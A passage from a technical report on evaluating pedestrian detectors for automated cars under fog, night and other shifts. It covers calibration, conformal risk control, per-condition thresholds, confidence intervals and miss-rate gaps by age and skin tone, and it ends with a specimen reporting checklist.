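If a group of 100 boxes has a mean confidence of 0.8 and 75 of them are correct, with a mean IoU of 0.8, the gap is 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2, while the ordinary calibration gap is 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05. The error for a class is the average gap across its groups, weighted by the number of boxes in each, and the final score is the mean error over all classes. Kuzucu and colleagues later simplified the gap to the difference between mean confidence and mean IoU, with an IoU of zero for boxes that match nothing.

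Low-scoring wrong boxes also lower the calibration error. When Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel boxes with a score of zero to a detector's output, the error fell but AP did not change. They therefore recommended measuring calibration only on the boxes that remain after thresholding.

### Why recalibration does not recover missed people

Developers can recalibrate a trained detector without retraining it. They run it on labelled validation images and fit a function that converts each raw score into one that better matches how often such detections are correct. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

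Kuzucu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to a Deformable DETR detector trained on Cityscapes. They fitted it on clear images and tested it on clear, foggy and otherwise corrupted ones. Lower is better for both errors:

| Test images | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | LRP before | LRP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | 20.3 | 9.0 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 10.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
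| Corrupted Cityscapes | 21.4 | 16.4 | 80.2 | 80.5 |

After recalibration, the scores are almost as reliable in artificial fog as in clear air, but the detector still makes far more errors in fog. Oksuz and colleagues had found the same pattern on BDD100K, where recalibrating Faster R-CNN's scores with a straight-line fit cut its calibration error from 26.5 to 9.8 but left its detection error (LRP) at 73.5.

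Recalibration cannot create a box for a pedestrian the detector missed, and the calibration error excludes such misses. Recalibration also ranks the boxes in nearly the same order, so it hardly changes the curve of miss rate against FPPI. It could still help a car with a fixed threshold if the detector produces a box but scores it too low. In the invented example, a function fitted on night images would add the missing 0.2 to every score, and the threshold of 0.7 would work again.

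Fitting the function on images from a different dataset can make calibration worse. Kuzucu and colleagues tested Deformable DETR on COCO, where its ordinary calibration error was 12.8. Isotonic regression lowered the error to 1.3 when they fitted it on COCO images, but raised it to 14.2 when they fitted it on Objects365, another photo collection.

Other researchers had tried to build calibration into training, but Kuzucu and colleagues found that simple recalibration beat the best of these methods by more than 7 points on COCO. A successor, *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), argued that training still matters if the network learns from a poor definition of a correct box. It studied tiny people in infrared drone images, for whom IoU is unreliable, and replaced IoU with a measure that does not depend on size. Distant pedestrians in street images may pose a similar problem.

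A detector can also reject a whole image as too unfamiliar. Oksuz and colleagues did this when the three highest-scoring boxes had a low average score. With Faster R-CNN, an unrelated picture received a higher uncertainty score than a driving image in about 97% of random pairs. However, the unrelated pictures contained no road users. A dark street with three clearly visible cars could pass the check even if the detector missed every pedestrian.

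### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a budget. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for errors that never increase as a model's output grows. Misses meet this condition because lowering the threshold only adds boxes.

The method needs *n* labelled calibration images. Let *R*(τ) be the average share of objects per image that the detector misses at threshold τ, and let α be the budget. The rule picks the highest threshold for which:

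*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R*(τ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

This is the same as requiring *R*(τ) ≤ α − (1 − α) / *n*. With 100 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the observed average can be at most 19.2%. With 10 images the limit is 12%, and with 1,000 it is 19.9%. A budget of 1% needs at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the detector must not miss anything.

The term 1 / (*n* + 1) accounts for the next image by treating everyone in it as missed. Even in this worst case, the average share of misses over all *n* + 1 images stays within the budget. If the next image is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, its expected share of misses is also within the budget.

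This argument requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration and test images would not change their joint probabilities. Images drawn at random from the same collection meet this requirement, but it fails when the calibration images come from clear days and the test images from the night.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets and test images, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so the error rate at a particular threshold can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a network that marks polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% for missed pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share of missed pixels was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

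An average miss rate across conditions can hide a dangerously high rate in one of them. Suppose 85% of the images show daytime streets, where the detector misses 15% of people, and 15% show night streets, where it misses 45%. The average is 19.5%, which meets a 20% limit even though the detector misses nearly half of the people at night.

Averaging over images also gives less weight to each person in a crowd. Suppose a detector finds the only pedestrian in one image and misses four of ten in another. The average share missed per image is 20%, but the detector has missed 4 of 11 people, or 36%.

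The rule does not limit false detections. Developers cannot simply replace the miss budget with a minimum precision, because precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail badly for errors that behave this way. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) showed that approximate control is still possible with enough calibration images. With *m* candidate thresholds and *n* calibration images, the error may exceed the budget by an amount on the order of √(log *m* / *n*). *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) showed that the original guarantee follows from the stability of the rule, a result that could help extend the guarantee to other errors.

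*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extended the method to test conditions that differ from the calibration set. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, the extension gives less weight to calibration data that seem unlike the test data. In an artificial test with sudden changes, it reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a limit of 20%. However, its guarantee includes a penalty for the remaining difference between the two sets of data, and the size of that penalty is unknown in practice.

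### A separate threshold for each condition

Taylor and colleagues instead calibrated a separate threshold for each weather condition. Their preprint from November 2026 tested YOLOv8x, a detector trained on COCO, without any further training. They used DAWN, with its web images of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, and BDD100K. The budget was 20% in every case:

| Test images | Source of the threshold | Objects missed | False detections per image |
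|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All DAWN conditions together | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each condition | Same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | Same night condition | Within 20% | 43–117 |

The DAWN results come from 200 random splits of the images into calibration and test sets. In 98% of the splits, the common threshold exceeded the budget in fog, so an unlucky split does not explain the failure.

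On BDD100K, a threshold that suits clear days misses too many objects at night. Lowering it enough to bring misses back within the allowed limit produces 43 to 117 false detections per image, depending on the night condition, or about 860 to 2,340 per second at 20 images per second. LAMR does not capture this effect because it excludes results beyond one false detection per image.

The threshold has to be very low partly because the detector never finds some objects. Taylor and colleagues reported that 11 to 18% of objects had no matching box even when they kept every box that scored at least 0.001. A 20% budget for missed objects therefore leaves little room for further misses, and no threshold could meet a 10% budget with this detector.

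These undetected objects also mean that the guarantee no longer strictly holds, because the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires every image to be within the budget at the lowest threshold. An image whose only pedestrian never gets a box breaks this condition. The practical effect may be small while the average stays below the budget.

Separate thresholds are less useful if the aim is to balance misses against false alarms. When Taylor and colleagues gave each kind of error a cost, thresholds for individual weather conditions resulted in 0.98 to 1.03 times the cost of a single threshold. They therefore proposed a setting, λ, for the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability *p* of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − *p* in expected false alarms and dropping it costs λ*p* in expected misses. The system should keep the box if:

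*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the system keeps boxes that have at least a 9.1% chance of being real. A second model estimates this chance, *p*, from the detector's output. Taylor and colleagues fitted this model on BDD100K, where its probabilities were accurate. In DAWN's fog images, however, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% limit were real. The model underestimated their chances, so the system probably discarded some real objects just below the limit. The full evaluation of this method, including a miss guarantee, was planned but not yet done.

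The study is a student-led preprint from Florida Gulf Coast University and covers a single detector that had no special training for traffic. It combines all object classes, so a detector that misses 20% of all objects could miss a much higher share of pedestrians. The guarantee for each condition applies only to images like those in its calibration set, so a guarantee based on DAWN's fog images does not extend to fog in another city.

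A car would also have to recognise the condition before it could switch thresholds, and the methods Taylor and colleagues tried for estimating weather from camera images could not reliably identify fog. Day and night are easier to tell apart. Researchers could use EuroCity's labelled validation images to run a test limited to pedestrians, setting the threshold of a street-trained detector on daytime images and then counting the people it misses at night with the same threshold.

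## What an evaluation under changed conditions should report

Many published accuracy losses are hard to interpret because the papers leave out facts that the researchers must have had. For example, Braun and colleagues did not give the share of night images in their mixed training set, and Mahin and colleagues did not explain why their rain set is so large. Reporting a short list of items, each of which guards against a particular error, would remove most of this guesswork.

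### Conditions, reference and labelling rules

A report should describe the places, cameras, seasons, light and weather in both the training and test images. Otherwise, readers may take a good score in familiar conditions as evidence of accuracy in unfamiliar ones. The description has to cover every dataset that influenced the detector, including pre-training data, unlabelled images used for adaptation, and images used to compare backbones or choose a threshold.

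When a detector is tested on new scenes, the report should also give the score of a reference detector trained on those scenes, so that readers don't mistake the difficulty of the images for a transfer loss. It should give the size of both training sets. Without a reference, researchers can still report the change in score, but they cannot tell how much of it better training data would remove.

A detector may find a person but draw a different box from the labelled one, so that the person is counted as missed. To let readers judge whether this could have happened, the report should state the shape of the boxes in both datasets, the IoU threshold, the height and visibility limits, and how the scoring treats riders, posters and ignore regions. If the labelling rules differ between training and test data, the report should add a second score at a looser IoU threshold.

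### Results for each condition

An evaluation should report a separate result for each condition, along with the number of images, recordings and persons that the result is based on. A single average can hide a failure in one condition, and without the counts, readers may mistake a difference of a few people for the effect of a condition such as fog.

Deshmukh and colleagues similarly objected that mAP combines several kinds of error in one figure. They proposed four further measurements on the target images: how many persons have at least one candidate box, how well the detector classifies objects when given the correct boxes, how accurately it places the boxes of its correct detections, and how well its confidence scores are calibrated. The first matters most for missed pedestrians, because if a two-stage detector never proposes a region around a person, improving its second stage cannot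 recover that person.

An evaluation should report the result for the worst condition along with the average, but the worst of many results is partly due to chance. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people in the long run in each of ten conditions, and researchers test it on 100 people in each. Chance alone would push the highest of the ten observed miss rates to about 26% on average. Testing the detector on new images from the apparently worst condition would show whether it really does worse there.

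### Reweighting to a common mix

Separate results for each condition can still mislead, because the overall miss rate rises with the share of partly hidden people even if the detector is unchanged.

To remove this effect, researchers can apply the same mix to every city. If *m*(*g*) is the miss rate in group *g* and *w*(*g*) is the chosen share of that group, the reweighted miss rate is:

*M* = Σ over *g* of *w*(*g*) × *m*(*g*)

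The table uses a common mix of 65% clearly visible and 35% partly hidden people. The detector works equally well in cities A and B, but in city C it really does do slightly worse with both groups:

| City | Share clearly visible | Missed, visible | Missed, partly hidden | Overall miss rate | Miss rate at the common mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 40% | 16% | 20.5% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 25% | 20.5% |
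| C | 50% | 12% | 44% | 28% | 23.2% |

The overall miss rate is 12 points higher in city C than in city A. At the common mix, the difference is 2.7 points, so most of the apparent loss comes from the crowding in C.

The overall rates are still worth publishing, because a resident of city C faces the 28% rate whatever its cause. The reweighted rate helps a developer choose a remedy. Training on local images makes sense if the detector does worse within each group, but a general weakness at detecting hidden people needs a different fix.

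A group that is absent from one city cannot be reweighted, and a small group with a large weight makes the result unstable. If city A had only 20 partly hidden people, their 35% weight alone would make the reweighted rate uncertain by more than 7 points either way. Groups should also be defined by both height and visibility, since a distant person and a half-hidden one are hard to detect for different reasons.

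LAMR is a geometric mean, so averaging two groups' LAMRs does not give the LAMR of the mixture. Researchers should first reweight the miss rate at each confidence threshold, then calculate LAMR from the resulting curve. False detections do not belong to any visibility group, so FPPI does not change unless researchers also reweight the images, for example by how busy the street is.

Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *ICON²*, used the same idea in reverse. They calculated the score that each group of images would have if only its mix mattered:

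ProxyAP(*a*) = Σ over *e* of *P*(*e* | *a*) × AP(*e*)

Here *a* is a group of images, *e* is a category such as "occluded", *P*(*e* | *a*) is the share of that category in the group, and AP(*e*) is the detector's score on the category over the whole dataset. If the measured scores differ between groups much more than the ProxyAP values do, the mix of categories explains little of the difference.

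They also corrected AP for the number of persons, which affects precision. They replaced the actual number of persons with a constant *N*. If *R* is the recall and *F* the number of false positives at some threshold, the normalised precision is:

*R* × *N* / (*R* × *N* + *F*)

### Confidence intervals

Mahin and colleagues' fog set contains 238 persons. If a detector finds 60% of them, how far might its recall be from 60% on other images of the same kind? For independent persons, the 95% interval is approximately:

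0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 238) = 0.60 ± 0.062

If a detector finds 60% of 238 people under changed conditions, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere between 54% and 66%. The loss is more uncertain than either recall because both scores vary. If the same detector found 70% of 238 other people in clear weather, the loss would be 10 points, with an interval of about ±8.5 points. Narrowing the interval for the 60% recall alone to ±2 points would take about 2,300 people.

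Even these intervals are too narrow, because a detector tends to find or miss people in the same image together. They share the same fog and glare, and often the same obstacle. With *k* people in each image, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two people in one image. With three people per image and a correlation of 0.3, the interval for 238 people grows from ±6.2 to ±7.9 points.

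Nobody needs to know ρ to allow for this. Researchers can resample whole recordings:

1. List all the recordings in the test set.
2. Draw the same number of recordings at random, allowing repeats, and keep every image in each one.
3. Recalculate the score from these images.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling single images would not be enough for EuroCity Persons, because the same person can appear in several images. For the transfer loss, both detectors should be scored on the same resampled set each time, so that differences in difficulty between recordings cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

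The unit of resampling has to match the claim. Resampling recordings shows how a result might change on other drives through the same cities, but a claim about new cities requires resampling whole cities. With only five or seven cities, as in Braun and colleagues' comparison of regions, resampling cities gives an unreliable interval that is usually too narrow, so it is better to report the result for each city.

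Results also vary from one training run to the next. One of the network designs that Feifel and colleagues trained eleven times had a mean LAMR of 11.6, with a 95% interval of 11.2 to 12.1 for the mean. The best run scored 10.9, so reporting only that run would have understated the mean by 0.7 points. The interval reflects only the randomness of training, because all the runs used the same test images.

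### A fixed threshold

A report should give the miss rate and FPPI at the same threshold in every condition, because LAMR does not test the choice of threshold. It should also say which images the researchers used to choose that threshold.

Feifel and colleagues suggested choosing the highest threshold at which a detector misses as few clearly visible people near the car as possible, ideally none. Seven of their 44 detectors missed one of the 348 nearby people even at a threshold of 0.01. The number of false detections at the chosen threshold had no clear relation to LAMR. The design with the worst LAMR on the reasonable subset had the fewest unrelated false detections, at 0.48 per image.

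Each threshold was chosen on the same images used for evaluation, so the near-absence of misses there is expected. A real test would apply the same threshold to new images. Even if the detector then found all of 348 people, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, assuming misses are independent from person to person. Conformal methods provide a more formal rule for choosing the threshold, under the conditions given earlier.

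### Errors that matter for braking

A woman standing directly in front of the car with her legs behind a bin may fall below the visibility limit of CityPersons' reasonable subset, and the detector then loses nothing by missing her. Feifel and colleagues used the pixel labels of the images to sort people and false detections by how much they matter to an automated car:

| Category | What it contains |
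|---|---|
| Foreground | People outside the three occlusion categories, at least 190 px tall |
| Background | People outside the three occlusion categories, under 190 px tall |
| Environmental occlusion | People whose boxes consist mostly of possible obstacles, such as cars or plants, or extend beyond the image |
| Crowd occlusion | People largely hidden by other people |
| Ambiguous occlusion | People hidden by both |
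| Scale error | False detections centred on a person but of the wrong size |
| Localisation error | Other false detections that overlap a person, with an IoU of at least 0.25 |
| Ghost detection | All remaining false detections |

The rule for environmental occlusion applies only if possible obstacles cover more than 70% of the box. So the woman behind the bin would normally count as foreground, and a detector that missed her would lose points.

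This scheme splits only the clearly visible people by size, so it still puts someone 80% hidden by a parked car ten metres ahead in the same environmental category as hidden people 80 metres away. For a car in a narrow street, the nearby hidden people may be the most important group, so a report should also split the occlusion categories by distance.

The false-detection categories can help explain why a detector makes more errors on a new dataset. If it produces many more scale and localisation errors there but no more ghost detections, different labelling rules are a more likely cause than unfamiliar streets.

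### Tests by skin tone

A detector can also work less well for some groups of people than for others. As with weather conditions, readers can see this difference only if researchers report results for each group separately.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared how well detectors find people with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K. They combined the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how easily skin burns, into two groups. Small figures were too hard to label consistently, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin in the validation images.

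They then tested eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, all trained on COCO. The table shows the mean AP:

| People counted | IoU threshold | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| All | 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Unoccluded only | 0.5 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 0.1 |
| Unoccluded only | 0.75 | 74.6 | 62.1 | 12.5 |

At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, the detectors did about equally well on people with lighter and darker skin. The large gap appears only at the stricter threshold, so it mainly reflects how closely the boxes fit. The gap could still matter for a car that estimates distance from the box, but it is weak evidence that detectors overlook people with darker skin.

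Wilson and colleagues checked whether occlusion or time of day could explain the lower accuracy on darker-skinned people. The gap remained when they removed occluded people. It also remained when they removed night images in a test with a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. At the strict threshold, that detector's gap was 5.5 points by day and 6.3 overall. At night, it did better with darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them.

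The labelling rules are a third possible cause. BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while COCO's usually do not. If people in one group carried more such items, the boxes that COCO-trained detectors drew around them would match BDD100K's less closely. The same network had a gap of 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K, which fits this explanation without proving it.

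The sample is also small. Wilson and colleagues estimated that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. All eight detectors show the gap, but their agreement adds less support than it seems to because they were tested on the same 100 people.

### Tests by age

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested four general detectors, including YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, and four pedestrian detectors, including CSP, on images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators independently labelled age and gender for people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, and a third person settled disagreements. For skin tone, they used existing labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K.

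The mean miss rates at an IoU threshold of 0.5 were:

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Across all images, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, a gap of 20.1 points. Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults. The average gap between the skin-tone groups was only 0.4 points, which agrees with Wilson and colleagues' result at the same IoU threshold. The gap between men and women was 0.1 points by day and 3.4 points at night, when the detectors missed a larger share of women.

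The earlier study *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) also found that 27 of 33 older detectors missed children more often than adults, with a miss rate 1.3 times as high on average.

Li and colleagues concluded that darkness widens the gap in miss rates between children and adults, but this is less certain. The gap grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points, but the percentages imply that the night images contained only 71 children. The uncertainty in the children's miss rate is therefore about ±11 points, far more than the 3-point change. The ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' fell from 2.2 to 1.7.

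Li and colleagues suggested that detectors miss children because they look small in the image. They showed that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they did not compare children with adults of the same pixel height. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult 31 metres away.

Whether to correct for size depends on the evaluation's purpose. A developer looking for the cause of a gap between children and adults should compare them at equal pixel height. If the gap disappears, the detector needs to get better at detecting small figures in general. A safety evaluation should compare them at equal distance, because a child's smaller size is part of the danger. Pixel height is a poor substitute for distance. Under Feifel and colleagues' 190-pixel limit, a 1.1-metre child would count as background until about 14 metres from the car,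 well inside the 22-metre braking distance.

### Disputes over confounding

Sudhakar and colleagues argued that a simple difference between groups can lead to the wrong remedy. If more of the images from poor districts were taken at night, for example, collecting more images there in the same way would not address the cause. They tested Faster R-CNN on BDD100K images from New York, divided into three equal groups by the area's median income.

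AP for pedestrians was 38.6 in low-income areas, 37.3 in middle-income areas and 29.7 in high-income areas. When Sudhakar and colleagues compared the areas within each level of occlusion, the standard deviation between the three scores fell only from 4.80 to 4.45. When they compared them within each size group, it rose to 5.89. For cars, however, size accounted for about half the difference between areas.

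The cause of the pedestrian gap remains unknown. The study controlled for one factor at a time because BDD100K had too few examples of combinations such as small, occluded pedestrians at night. Its results are also correlations, so a factor that reduces the gap when controlled for may be a proxy for another factor.

None of these studies tested a current detector. The direction of the age gap is well supported, but its size may have changed since then, as the loss at night has.

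### Objections to detailed reports

Splitting results by many conditions leaves few people in each combination. Four weather conditions, three heights, three levels of visibility and two age groups make 72 combinations, and Li and colleagues had only 71 children in all their night data. If researchers tested every combination for a difference at the 5% level, three or four would look significant by chance. They should choose a few comparisons before the test, such as nearby children at night, and publish plain counts for the remaining combinations. Other researchers can then pool the counts from several studies.

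Labelling is also expensive. Wilson and colleagues obtained skin-tone labels for 4,000 people across BDD100K's training and validation images, a quarter of the number they thought necessary. But many of the items need no new labels. For example, EuroCity Persons already has tags for occlusion and for images with lens flare, motion blur or raindrops in front of the camera, so researchers can calculate separate results for these conditions from existing detections.

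The strongest objection to a weighted score is that there is no agreed weighting of conditions. Suppose detector X misses 8% of visible people and 45% of hidden people, while detector Y misses 12% and 38%. X misses fewer people overall on a street where 80% are visible (15.4% against 17.2%), but Y misses fewer where only half are visible (25% against 26.5%). Choosing a common mix therefore partly means judging which streets matter. That is a good reason to publish the separate miss rates with any weighted score, so that a city can calculate the ranking for its own mix.

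### A specimen report

The 2018 EuroCity day-night experiment is one of the better-controlled tests. The table shows what a report on its daytime detector would contain. The test counts are estimates based on the dataset's totals and the 30% of the data used for testing.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, pre-trained on ImageNet |
| Training conditions | EuroCity Persons by day; about 21,000 pedestrians |
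| Test conditions | EuroCity Persons by day and at night; same camera, different brightness curves |
| Test images | About 12,000 by day, 2,100 at night |
| Test pedestrians | About 55,000 by day, 10,600 at night, before the height and visibility limits; number counted in the score **missing** |
| Labelling rules | Tight boxes; IoU above 0.5; over 40 px tall and under 40% occluded; riders ignored; posters count as errors |
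| LAMR by day | 14.5 |
| LAMR at night (worst condition) | 33.4 |
| Mean of day and night | 24.0 |
| Target-trained reference at night | 18.6, with a training set of the same size |
| Transfer loss | 14.8 points |
| Confidence interval | **Missing**; one split of the data |
| Misses and false detections at a threshold fixed by day | **Missing** |
| Score at a common mix of height and visibility | **Missing** |
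| Misses within braking distance | **Missing** for the daytime detector at night |
| Results by rain, street lighting or city | **Missing** |
| Results by age and skin tone | **Missing** |

Braun and colleagues plotted recall and precision by pedestrian height at two thresholds, but only for detectors tested in the same lighting they were trained in. Li and colleagues later added age labels to some of the EuroCity images and tested other detectors on those images.

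Filling most of the gaps would take little work. Anyone who retrains the day and night detectors can save the detections on the labelled validation images and use them to calculate the fixed-threshold results, the reweighted scores and the intervals, with no new labelling. But the validation set has only about 700 night images, so the intervals for groups such as nearby hidden people would be wide. Results by street lighting would need new labels for each night image, and results by skin tone would need different images, because Li and colleagues found too few people with darker skin in EuroCity Persons to compare.
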